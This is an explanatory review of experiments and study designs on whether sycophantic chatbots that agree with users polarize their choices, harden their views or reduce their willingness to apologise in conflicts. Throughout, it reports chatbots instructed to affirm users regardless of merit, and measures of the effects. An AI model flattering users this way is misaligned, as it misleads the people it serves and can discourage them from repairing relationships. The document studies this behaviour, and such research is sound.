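| 55 | 55 | Either | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | Cookery | 10 |
| 55 | 65 | Pottery | 10 |
| 65 | 65 | Either | 0 |

On average, people like the class they choose 5 points more than the one they reject. Their second ratings have new errors that cancel out over many people, so the average gap in ratings between chosen and rejected classes rises from 0 to 5 points, even though the choice caused none of the increase.

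Chen and Risen also had some participants give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still spread apart in favour of the item people later chose. Choosing may also change preferences, but to show this, an experiment has to find more spread than appears when both ratings come before the choice.

Comparing the spread after an agreeing chat with the spread after a neutral one only partly solves the problem. In the example, someone who chose by tossing a coin would show no average spread, because the choice would be unrelated to their preferences. A chatbot that helped people work out what they wanted would make their choices match their preferences more closely, which would increase the spread even if their preferences stayed the same. Grouping people by a leaning they stated before the chat is safer, because the chatbot cannot have influenced that leaning.

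### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann grouped people in this way in the largest test so far of how agreeing chatbots affect choices. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each person ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The set came from earlier research, so they could not pick decisions to suit a particular result. Participants might decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Real money depended on 24 of the 30 decisions.

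Each decision followed the same steps:

1. Participants read about the decision and answered two questions to show that they understood it.
2. They clicked one of two buttons to say which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".
3. The software assigned them at random to no chat, the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic one. Everyone experienced each condition three or four times.
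4. Those with a chatbot talked to it for between two and a half and four minutes.
5. They made the decision and said how certain they were of it.

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the difference between the average choice of people who leaned "up", towards the larger amount, and that of people who leaned "down". They estimated the chatbot's effect with this regression:

Choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

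LeanUp is 1 for people who leaned up and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. Chat is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for those who didn't. Choices are measured in standard deviations (SD) of the choices people made without a chat, which puts dollars and counting jobs on one scale. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down differed by β₀, which was 1.03 SD. The chat changes the choices of people who leaned up by β₁ and those of people who leaned down by β₂, so it changes polarization by β₁ − β₂.

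| Compared with no chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who leaned up (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on people who leaned down (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in polarization (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot mostly raised points for the user's side, yet it moved people's choices closer together. If the standard deviation for the $3 decision were $1, then without a chat, people who leaned towards sending a lot would send $1.03 more than the others. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they would send only 81 cents more.

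The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, and in ten of these the result was at least marginally significant (*p* < 0.10). Chance alone would produce about three results at that level, counting both directions. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginal sign of the groups moving apart. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable differences between types of decision, but some of these comparisons are imprecise. The estimate for moral decisions was about −0.07 SD, with a margin of error wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

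The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on polarization compared with no chat. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.04 SD, so a large increase in polarization is unlikely. But people's choices remained further apart than with the ordinary chatbot (*p* < 0.001), so the extra agreement did affect them. These results combine two underlying models. With the more sycophantic prompt, GPT-4o still brought choices together by about 0.1 SD, while GPT-5.2 had no detectable effect.

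β₁ − β₂ measures where people ended up, much like the signed shift D does for ratings. Nobody argued against the choices after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether either chatbot made them harder to change.

### Surer of a different choice

After each decision, participants said how certain they were that their choice was close to the best one for them. The ordinary chatbot raised this certainty by 0.14 SD in the seven decisions with a correct answer and by 0.12 SD in the other 23. But people had on average moved away from their initial leanings, so many were probably surer of a choice they had partly revised. A researcher who had measured only certainty, and knew that the chatbot favoured the user's side, would probably have concluded that it was entrenching those leanings.

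Conlon and Schwardmann also measured people's confidence that the "up" side was right. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap in confidence between people who leaned up and people who leaned down fell by 0.05 SD, which could be chance. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap grew by 0.12 SD, which was statistically significant.

The more sycophantic chatbot therefore left polarization about where it would have been without a chat, but made people more confident in their original side. The increase in confidence looks more like hardening than any other result in this experiment, but it is only a possible sign, because certainty doesn't reliably predict resistance. Some of the extra confidence may also have been justified, because in decisions with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.04 to 0.10 SD, depending on the analysis, although only the larger estimate was significant.

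### Why choices moved together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot raised useful considerations that people had neglected. About 38% of the points the ordinary chatbot made did not support the user's side, and these may have been the ones that mattered. Someone who leans towards sending money to a stranger has probably already thought about generosity, but is less likely to have considered that the money might get lost on the way.

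Three results fit this explanation. The ordinary chatbot reduced the size of errors by 0.12 SD in decisions with a correct answer, so people seem to have learned something. Choices converged less in decisions where the chatbot's points were more one-sided. They converged more when people had misunderstood the decision at first (−0.36 SD, compared with −0.19), as we would expect if the chatbot were filling gaps in their knowledge. This difference could be due to chance, however.

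The evidence against other explanations varies in strength. If people had reacted against flattery, more flattery should have brought their choices closer together, but the opposite happened. If extra thinking time were responsible, choices should have converged most in the decisions that took longest, but they didn't. This second result is weaker evidence because the decisions differed in many other ways and nobody was assigned to think for longer.

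Carelessness could also make the two groups' choices more similar, since random choices don't depend on a person's leaning. This matters most for the three decisions with only two options, where someone who already plans to choose an option can't choose it more strongly. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty that the "up" option was right, the estimate shrank from −0.207 SD (in the regression that adjusts for differences between people and decisions) to −0.134 SD. So about a third of the effect depends on how three of the 30 decisions are scored. Carelessness also wouldn't explain why people's answers became more accurate.

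The chatbot may also have encouraged compromise. In one published transcript, a participant was reluctant to pay into a group fund, and the ordinary chatbot suggested "a moderate amount (like 40-50%)". If it often made such suggestions to people on both sides, their choices would converge even if they had learned nothing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these suggestions from that of new considerations. Researchers could separate them by giving some participants the same considerations as a list, with no recommendation.

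The result may also not apply well to firmly held views. The average chat lasted three minutes, and most of the decisions were unfamiliar, with people forming their leanings only moments before. In about 86% of chats, the participant sent the opening message the software had written, so the chatbot was often supporting a view that the participant had expressed only by clicking and sending a ready-made sentence. Ben, by contrast, has defended the congestion charge to his friends for years and would find it embarrassing to back down. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved.

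These results partly agree with those of Rathje and colleagues. In both studies, chatbots without instructions to agree did not make people significantly more extreme. The results conflict only for chatbots that researchers told to support the user. These made political attitudes more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' study but did not push choices apart in this one, perhaps because people care more about gun control than about how to divide $3.

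### What 249 experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to forecast the result for the ordinary chatbot. The survey described the experiment and all 30 decisions. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would push choices further apart, and only 10% predicted a convergence at least as large as the one found in the experiment. The 10% figure is based on the smaller estimate of convergence, −0.134 SD, because that version of the measure matches what the survey described.

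Only six experts predicted that the chatbot would make people's choices converge even though sycophancy itself pushes them apart. Most of the others who predicted convergence expected sycophancy to backfire.

Most experts who read descriptions of these decisions predicted that they would show polarization, which helps to answer the complaint that the decisions could never have shown it. But the experts could have been wrong about these decisions even if they were right about others. They volunteered through professional mailing lists, and most made only the overall forecast, which carried no reward for accuracy. The 110 who continued to a paid section forecast each decision separately, and even they expected only a small effect, averaging +0.08 SD.

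### Conflicts and apologies

Cheng and colleagues studied how people judge their own part in a conflict and whether they try to repair it. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants and published the results in *Science* in March 2026.

The first two experiments used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum users had judged the writer at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either affirmed or condemned the writer's actions. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

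Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers into a score for willingness to repair the relationship. The table gives the estimated difference between affirming and condemning replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
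|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source detectably changed them. In the second experiment, the effect was larger among people who considered the adviser more objective.

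The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. They knew the history and the other person, so one source of advice may have mattered less. In the live experiment, people's average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 after talking to the affirming chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the condemning one. People gave these ratings only after the chat, so the ratings don't show how much their views changed.

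The letters in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues come closest to behaviour. Participants who imagined being in a dispute also wrote a message to the other person in it. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. That is a large difference in something people wrote freely. The letters also support the ratings, because nobody had asked these participants to rate their guilt before they wrote.

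But apologising to an imaginary person is easy because there is no angry friend to face. The letters could also have influenced the ratings, since participants wrote them first. Someone who has just written "I'm sorry, I was selfish" may feel obliged to rate themselves as less in the right. Researchers could check this by having half the participants write first and the other half rate first.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the imagined disputes, the alternative reply told people that they were in the wrong. Both experiments therefore compared affirmation with condemnation, which makes their results ambiguous. The 25-point difference in apologies, for example, may have arisen because affirmation discouraged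 apologies, because condemnation encouraged them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and report that people often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit support.

### No added blame against a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a preregistered study of 1,099 people, which they summarise in a footnote to their work on personal advice. They suspected that discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot might worsen people's opinion of the other person. But after a single conversation about conflict scenarios, the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame towards the other person or make participants less likely to consider that person's perspective than the neutral one did.

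The study by Ibrahim's team had enough participants that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results. If the participants were split evenly between two groups, a standard test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 SD. The confidence intervals that Cheng and colleagues give for their live experiment imply effects of about 0.6 SD on participants' belief that they were in the right and about 0.26 SD on their willingness to repair. Ibrahim's team would very probably have detected an effect of either size, but could have missed a much smaller one.

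The choice of comparison could explain the gap by itself. If a neutral group in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues had averaged 5.1 for being in the right, almost all of the difference between 4.2 and 5.2 would come from the condemning chatbot, and we would expect a study with a neutral chatbot to find very little effect. If the neutral group had averaged 4.3, most of the difference would come from affirmation, and something else would have to explain the gap.

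The studies also asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other person's blame and perspective. Someone who cancelled on a friend at the last minute may decide that cancelling was reasonable without deciding that the friend was wrong to be upset. A chatbot that affirms the user could change the first judgement but not the second.

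The chatbots also had different instructions. The affirming one in the live experiment was told to treat the user's actions as morally acceptable, whereas the sycophantic one that Ibrahim and colleagues used was told to agree with the user's views and support them. The second kind can sympathise with someone who feels hurt without saying who behaved badly. The disputes may matter as well, because Cheng and colleagues chose imagined disputes in which most observers thought the character the participant played was at fault, so affirmation was more likely to mislead.

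Finally, participants may not have seen the neutral chatbot as neutral. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from its replies, but it still had only the user's side of the story, and a calm reply that accepts the user's account can look like support. Both chatbots could then have increased blame by the same amount, and comparing them would show no difference. Adding a group that judged the same conflict without any chat would show whether this happened.

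## Following the same people over weeks and months

Most of the experiments described so far ended on the day they began, so they can't show whether a rise in certainty lasts. Suppose Ben's certainty about the congestion charge rises from 60 to 68 during a friendly chat. He may be back at 60 by the next morning or still at 68 in six months. Giving him a counterargument the same afternoon doesn't show which, because he can still remember what the chatbot told him.

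Some effects of a chat disappear within weeks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Advice on health, careers or relationships initially lowered people's well-being compared with a chat about hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later.

Other effects may appear only after repeated chats. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. By the end, belief that AI is conscious was about 5 points higher (out of 100) among people given a warm version that behaved like a friend than among those given a cold version. In a separate group who had only one chat, there was no detectable difference between the two versions a month later.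 The belief may take many chats to form, or one chat may create it and it may fade within the month. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a *panel*, a study that questions the same people several times.

### A schedule for the panel

A panel on hardening could run for ten weeks, with three randomly assigned groups: an agreeing chatbot, a neutral chatbot and no chat.

| Week | What happens | What it is for |
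|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone rates their position and certainty | Establishes which side each person is on |
| 1 | Everyone answers the same questions again | Shows how much answers vary when nobody has tried to change them |
| 2–5 | The chatbot groups have one chat a week about the charge, and all groups answer the questions every week | Shows whether effects build up, level off or wear out |
| 9 | Everyone answers the questions, with no chat | Shows what remains a month after the last chat |
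| 10 | A random half of each group reads a counterargument, and everyone rates their position | Tests resistance |

In weeks 2 to 5, people should answer the questions just before each chat, so that their answers show what remains of the previous week's effect. The researchers also need one set of answers straight after the final chat, so that they can work out what share of the immediate effect is left in week 9.

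The counterargument comes last because it may change the views that the earlier waves are meant to track. It comes a week after the previous rating so that people feel less bound by their earlier answer. The researchers can then calculate H, the measure of resistance from the two-by-two design, long after any good mood has worn off.

The no-chat group has to answer every survey too. People who state a view repeatedly tend to become clearer about it, so the surveys alone might make views firmer.

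### Telling change from ordinary variation

If nothing happens between the two baseline waves, any difference between a person's answers is ordinary variation. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 14 points. Each difference contains the variation in two answers, so the standard deviation of a single answer is 14 / √2, or about 10.

This makes it risky to count how many people's views hardened. With that much variation, about 24% of people would score at least 10 points higher one week than the week before, even if their views never changed. If a researcher found that a quarter of users became much more certain after talking to a chatbot, this variation alone might explain the result.

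#### The mixed model

Researchers usually analyse panels with a *mixed model*, a regression that allows each person their own usual level and their own rate of change. For the agreeing and neutral groups during the weeks of chats, it could be:

Certainty = β₀ + β₁ × Week + β₂ × Agree + β₃ × Agree × Week + u + v × Week + error

Agree is 1 for people with the agreeing chatbot and 0 for people with the neutral one, and Week is the number of weeks since the second baseline. The average certainty of the neutral group starts at β₀ and changes by β₁ per week. β₂ is the gap between the groups at the start, which random assignment should keep close to zero. For each person, *u* is the difference between their starting level and their group's, and *v* is the difference between their rate of change and their group's.

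The most important coefficient is β₃, the *condition-by-time effect*. Suppose the neutral group rises from 60 to 64 over four weeks and the agreeing group rises from 60 to 66. Then β₁, the neutral group's weekly rise, is 1 point, and β₃, the agreeing group's additional weekly rise, is 0.5 points. Agreement accounts for 2 points of the agreeing group's 6-point rise, but researchers who tested only an agreeing chatbot would have attributed all 6 to agreement.

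People's answers often change over time in ways that have little to do with the experimental condition they are in. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of them used a personalised version. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated exposure, whichever version they used. Since everyone talked to an AI, these changes could partly come from answering the same questions every day.

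A straight line can also misdescribe what happened. If agreement raised certainty by 4 points in the first week and then had no further effect, a straight-line model would spread that jump over the whole month. A safer approach is to estimate the difference between the groups separately at each wave, then check whether the pattern looks like a jump, a climb or a decline.

Measuring change within each person also makes the study more precise. Suppose people's usual levels of certainty have a standard deviation of 20, and their answers vary around those levels with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of a final score is then 20² + 10² = 500. Subtracting each person's starting score removes their usual level and leaves only the variation in the two answers, so the variance of the change is 10² + 10² = 200. A study that measures change therefore needs two fifths as many people to detect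 the same effect as one that compares only final scores.

The same separation helps to interpret what people do during the chats. If the people who write the most are also the most certain, long chats may build certainty, or people who were already certain may have more to say. Comparing Ben's talkative weeks with his quiet weeks removes stable differences between him and other people. But something else may have made him both talkative and certain in a given week, so this comparison isn't as good as random assignment.

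#### Why a higher correlation isn't hardening

Some researchers might prefer to compare the correlation between waves. If answers in week 5 predict answers in week 9 more closely in the agreeing group than in the neutral one, the agreeing group's views seem to have become more stable. But this correlation also depends on measurement error.

Suppose nobody's true position changes, and true positions have a standard deviation of 20 across people. The correlation between two waves is then equal to the *reliability* of the measure, which is the share of the variance that comes from true differences between people:

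- With a single question whose error has a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.5.
- With the average of four such questions, the error has a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8.

The views are equally stable in both cases. If chatting helped people work out what they thought, their answers would contain less error and the correlation would rise, even if a good argument could still change their minds as easily as before. The correlation also wouldn't change if everyone's views shifted by the same amount, for example if all participants became 10 points more favourable to the charge.

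In 1969, the sociologist David Heise showed how to separate measurement error from real change with three waves of data. Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between waves 1 and 2, 0.72 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.648 between waves 1 and 3. The reliability of the measure is then 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.8, and the correlation between people's true positions in neighbouring waves is 0.648 / 0.72 = 0.9. The method works because error lowers all three correlations by the same proportion, while real change has more time to accumulate between waves 1 and 3. It assumes that the measure is equally reliable at every wave. That assumption fails if chatting changes how clear people are about their views, so researchers need to estimate reliability separately from several waves before the chats and several after.

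### When people leave

People can drop out of a panel, and they are more likely to if they dislike their chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot in another experiment, a majority picked the one that agreed with them. Uneven dropout can create a difference between the groups even if the chatbots don't change anyone's views.

Suppose a study assigns 100 people to an agreeing chatbot and 100 to a challenging one. Half of each group are easy-going and start with a certainty of 60. The rest hate being contradicted and start at 80. If neither chatbot changes anyone's certainty, both groups should finish with an average of 70. But if 25 of those who hate contradiction leave the challenging group, the average of the remaining 75 people is (50 × 60 + 25 × 80) / 75 = 66.7. Agreement then appears to have made people 3.3 points more certain than challenge did.

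Measuring each person's change would fix this, because everybody who stays has a change of zero. But it wouldn't be enough if the two kinds of people reacted differently to being challenged. Suppose challenge makes the easy-going people 6 points less certain and the others 6 points more certain, so the true average effect is zero. The same 25 people leave before the final survey, and the researchers have to decide how to handle their missing answers.

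| Treatment of the 25 missing people | Estimated effect of challenge |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | −2.0 |
| Assume that they did not change | −1.5 |
| Assume that they changed as much as people who stayed and had started at the same level | 0 |
| Allow any average change from −20 to +20 | Between −6.5 and +3.5 |

The third method gives the right answer here because starting certainty shows who hates being contradicted. It would fail if the people most annoyed by the challenge were the ones who left, because they would have changed more than similar people who stayed. The last method doesn't rely on the two groups changing equally, but the range it gives is often too wide to be useful.

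Equal dropout doesn't rule out bias either. If 25 easy-going people got bored with the agreeing chatbot and left, both groups would have lost a quarter of their members. In the first example, where no chatbot had any effect, the agreeing group's average would rise to 73.3 and the false difference would double to 6.7 points. Researchers should therefore compare how many people left each group and how those people answered at the start. Better still, they can let people stop chatting but keep paying them to answer the surveys, and analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to.

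### Planning for decay

Research on persuasion is the best guide to how much of an effect might last. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, told AI models to persuade British adults to take a particular stance on a political issue. In the first of three studies, they asked participants about the issue again a month after the conversation with GPT-4o. About 36% of the immediate effect remained in a set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% in a set covering many more.

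These models were meant to change people's positions, whereas an agreeing chatbot supports the position a person already has. The effect of agreement might fade faster because agreement gives people less to remember, or it might last longer because their friends, habits and news sources still fit the view. Nobody has measured how long the effect lasts for agreeing chatbots, so the persuasion figures are only a starting point for deciding how many people to recruit.

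Suppose agreement raises certainty by 4 points on the day, about as much as Rathje and colleagues found. If 36% to 42% of that remains after a month, the difference will be 1.4 to 1.7 points. Assuming the same variance of 200 as before, a study needs about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference, and 1,100 to 1,500 per group for the same chance of detecting the later one. Testing resistance takes even more people, because it involves splitting both groups in half and comparing two differences. This requires four times as many people in total to detect an effect of the same size.

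Repeating the chats might make the task easier. If each weekly chat added 4 points and people kept 80% of their gains from one week to the next, they would be up 11.8 points after the fourth chat and 4.8 points a month later. This estimate is probably optimistic, because by the fourth chat the user has heard most of the reasons. The chatbot's appeal may also wear off. People in the study by Kirk and colleagues initially found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points.

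A single follow-up can't show how an effect fades over time. If 40% of the effect is left after a month, it may have settled there or may still be falling towards zero. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, measured attitudes to legal kidney markets and free trade straight after a chat with GPT-3.5, and again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks, only the arguments told as stories still had a detectable effect, although at eighteen weeks there was a detectable change across all the arguments combined.

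Parts of an effect may also fade at different speeds. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, participants sometimes argued against their own views while an AI defended those views. The researchers suggest that the AI's arguments held people's attitudes in place at first. But people may have forgotten those arguments sooner than the ones they came up with themselves, which would let their attitudes shift later. If so, an AI's support can protect people's attitudes less over time than same-day measurements suggest.

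### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

The longest experiment on agreement itself is the fourth of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues. They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and report results for 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, of 7 to 20 turns each. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions.

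In each session, participants picked one of 16 topics. The researchers had written the topics around choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do harm when the user may be making a mistake.

| Outcome | Agreeing chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (*d* = 0.19) |
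| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself as better than average | No significant difference |
| Certainty after each session | No significant difference |

People also felt more understood by the agreeing chatbot, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, while their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. They were more certain than people with the challenging chatbot, but not reliably more certain than people with the neutral one. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and lasted, but increased certainty did not explain it.

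This is weaker evidence that weeks of agreement don't harden views than it first appears, because the study did not follow any single view. People could discuss a friendship on Monday and their sleep on Wednesday. Suppose a person starts each new topic with a certainty of 60 and the chat raises it to 65. Their score would be 65 in all 12 sessions, so the line would be flat even if every one of those views had become firmer and stayed that way.

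The comparison between groups is more informative than the flat line. If agreement generally made people surer of whatever they had just discussed, those with the agreeing chatbot should have scored higher throughout, but the study detected no such difference. With about 340 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations but could have missed smaller ones. In a separate experiment by the same team with 391 people, participants rated the agreeing chatbot higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do (*d* = 0.39). People may believe a chatbot has made them certain even when they are no more certain than others.

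It is also unclear how certain people would have been without a chatbot. The no-AI group answered only the first and last surveys, so it gives no comparison for the certainty ratings after each session.

Dropout doesn't seem to explain the results. About 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and 90% of the no-AI group completed both of their surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions. Their method for handling missing answers assumes that people who left resembled those who stayed and had given similar answers before. Their weekly models gave each person a separate starting level but not a separate rate of change. The original plan included both, but allowed the simpler version if the fuller one failed to run properly. The simpler version can make a condition-by-time effect look more certain than it is. That matters little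 for the certainty scores, which stayed flat, but more for the finding that people's sense of being understood grew faster with the agreeing chatbot.

The researchers have published their data, so somebody could look for participants who returned to the same topic several times. But those people would be unusual, because someone who keeps raising the same problem probably hasn't made up their mind about it.

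### What other panels measured

Kirk and colleagues came close to tracking political views under repeated use. About 1,000 of their 2,028 participants discussed British policy with the AI and rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. But they also chose a topic from a menu of 25 each time. The AI argued for the policy whatever the user thought, so it agreed with supporters and disagreed with opponents. Splitting the results by people's initial views would help, but the study did not measure resistance.

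*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* solved the problem of self-chosen topics. Each participant picked an issue and described their position, and a language model condensed this into a statement that the person could correct. Participants rated their agreement with that same statement before the chat, after it, and at least four weeks later in what looked like an unrelated survey. Of 1,983 people, 82% returned. Whether the AI had agreed or disagreed with them made no detectable difference to how extreme their attitudes were, either on the day of the chat or at the follow-up. This is evidence against a lasting effect on extremity, but each person had only one chat of up to four exchanges, and the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison.

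In a trial by Soh and colleagues, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), participants answered daily surveys for four days to establish a baseline. They then spent four days on exercises about their careers, some in several chats with a GPT-4o agent and others in an online journal. Talking to the agent left people less committed to their career plans than writing alone did. The agent was meant to help people reflect, so the trial provides little evidence about a chatbot that praises whatever plan a user describes.

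## Accounting for who chooses an agreeing chatbot

Outside experiments, people choose whether to use a chatbot, which one to use and what to ask it. This *self-selection* makes users differ from non-users before they send their first message. Political scientists face the same problem with partisan news. *Persuading the Enemy* (2019) examines whether people's choice of media causes polarization or merely reflects it.

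### How users can look hardened when the chatbot did nothing

In a hypothetical population, settled people average 80 on a certainty scale and open-minded people average 60. If settled people make up 60% of chatbot users but only 30% of non-users, users will average 72 and non-users 66. Users would score 6 points higher in a survey even if no chatbot had affected anyone's certainty. Adding a counterargument to the survey wouldn't solve this problem, because settled people would probably resist it better too.

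The same doubt applies to other surveys of users. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but point out that it is unclear whether the conversations cause the distress or people who are already distressed seek them out.

Leaving out non-users doesn't solve the problem, because users also choose between chatbots. Someone who hates contradiction may drop a blunt chatbot for a friendlier one, or tell their current one to be more supportive. People with agreeing chatbots will then have firmer views than people with blunt ones, even if the chatbots had no effect, because stubborn people chose the agreeing ones.

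People also choose which questions to bring to a chatbot. Ben might ask one about the congestion charge, which he made up his mind about long ago, but talk to his sister about whether to move house, which he can't decide. His view on the congestion charge will be firmer whether or not the chatbot affected it, so even comparing one person's views with each other can mislead. Conversely, if someone takes only unresolved questions to a chatbot, their views on those questions will seem less firm, which could hide any hardening the chatbot caused.

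Researchers can try to adjust for these differences by comparing users and non-users of the same age and education who were equally certain of their views beforehand. But they can only adjust for traits they measured, and few surveys measure how much people dislike being contradicted.

### What chat logs leave out

Logs of real conversations are good evidence of where people encounter agreement from chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of conversations, in which sycophantic replies were most common in relationship advice. Logs are much weaker evidence of how that agreement affects people. A user who ends with "Now I'm sure" may have been sure all along, and the data include only people who chose to chat and topics those people chose to raise. The logs also usually stop when the user closes the window.

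Users can also steer a chatbot towards agreement by asking only about the benefits of what they already favour. If the most certain users do this most, their certainty will produce more agreement, and the two will be correlated in the logs even if agreement doesn't harden anyone's views.

It is unclear how much people steer their conversations with chatbots. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was slightly more one-sided over whole conversations than in its replies to the standard opening messages, which is consistent with some steering. But the more sycophantic chatbot was less one-sided over whole conversations, at 59 percentage points compared with 66 in its replies to the opening messages. Both differences could be due to chance, and people had little reason to steer a three-minute chat about an unfamiliar decision.

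Steering can also bias randomized experiments. If researchers group participants by how much the chatbot agreed with them in the transcript, they reintroduce self-selection. They should instead compare participants by the chatbot they were assigned, regardless of what it said.

### What random assignment leaves out

Random assignment prevents stubborn people from collecting in one group. But it also makes some people talk to chatbots they would never have chosen, and the measured effect is an average over everyone.

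Suppose that 55% of people would choose an agreeing chatbot over a neutral one. It raises their certainty by 2 points, but it would raise everyone else's by 8. An experiment that assigns people at random will find an average effect of:

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.7 points

This is more than double the effect on the people who would use it. They might move less because they already hear plenty of agreement elsewhere, while the arguments are new to people who wouldn't use it.

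The average can also be too low for people who would choose the chatbot. If the effect were 8 points for them and 2 points for everyone else, perhaps because they trust the chatbot more, the experiment would find an average of 5.3. In *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) raise a similar concern about partisan news, which might mainly persuade the people least likely to watch it.

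In the original example, the 2 points are relevant to a developer who wants to offer an optional supportive mode, because only people who like that mode will turn it on. If the developer wants to make the standard chatbot more agreeable instead, the 4.7 points are relevant, because everyone will get it. People who would prefer a neutral chatbot may also have trouble finding one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model raised more points for the user's side than against it.

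### Letting some people choose

To recover both effects, Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, keep random assignment but add an arm in which people choose for themselves. With the numbers above, and an average certainty of 60 after a neutral chat, the three arms would look like this:

| Arm | Which chatbot people get | Average certainty |
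|---|---|---|
| Assigned neutral | Neutral for everyone | 60.0 |
| Assigned agreeing | Agreeing for everyone | 64.7 |
| Free choice | Agreeing for the 55% who pick it, neutral for the rest | 61.1 |

People who would pick the neutral chatbot get it in both the first and third arms, so they contribute the same amount to both averages. The 1.1-point difference between those averages must come from the 55% who pick the agreeing chatbot, so the effect on them is 1.1 / 0.55 = 2 points. The second and third arms differ by 3.6 points, and only the other 45% get a different chatbot in each, so the effect on them is 3.6 / 0.45 = 8 points.

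Comparing the two groups inside the free-choice arm would be a mistake. Suppose that people who prefer the agreeing chatbot would average 64.5 after a neutral chat, and the others 54.5. In the free-choice arm, the first group would average 66.5 and the second 54.5. The chatbot would have caused only 2 points of that 12-point gap.

The same method works for resistance. Researchers would measure how far a counterargument moves people in each of the three arms and use those figures in place of the averages.

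The main drawback is lower precision. With the variance of 200 used earlier to plan a panel, a study needs about 140 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 4.7 points. It needs about 2,600 per arm to detect the 2-point effect on people who would choose the chatbot, because that effect produces a difference of only 1.1 points between arms. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a guide to software for this method, gives a real example using Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama, in which the standard error was 5.1 points for the average effect and 13.1 points for the effect on people who would choose the treatment.

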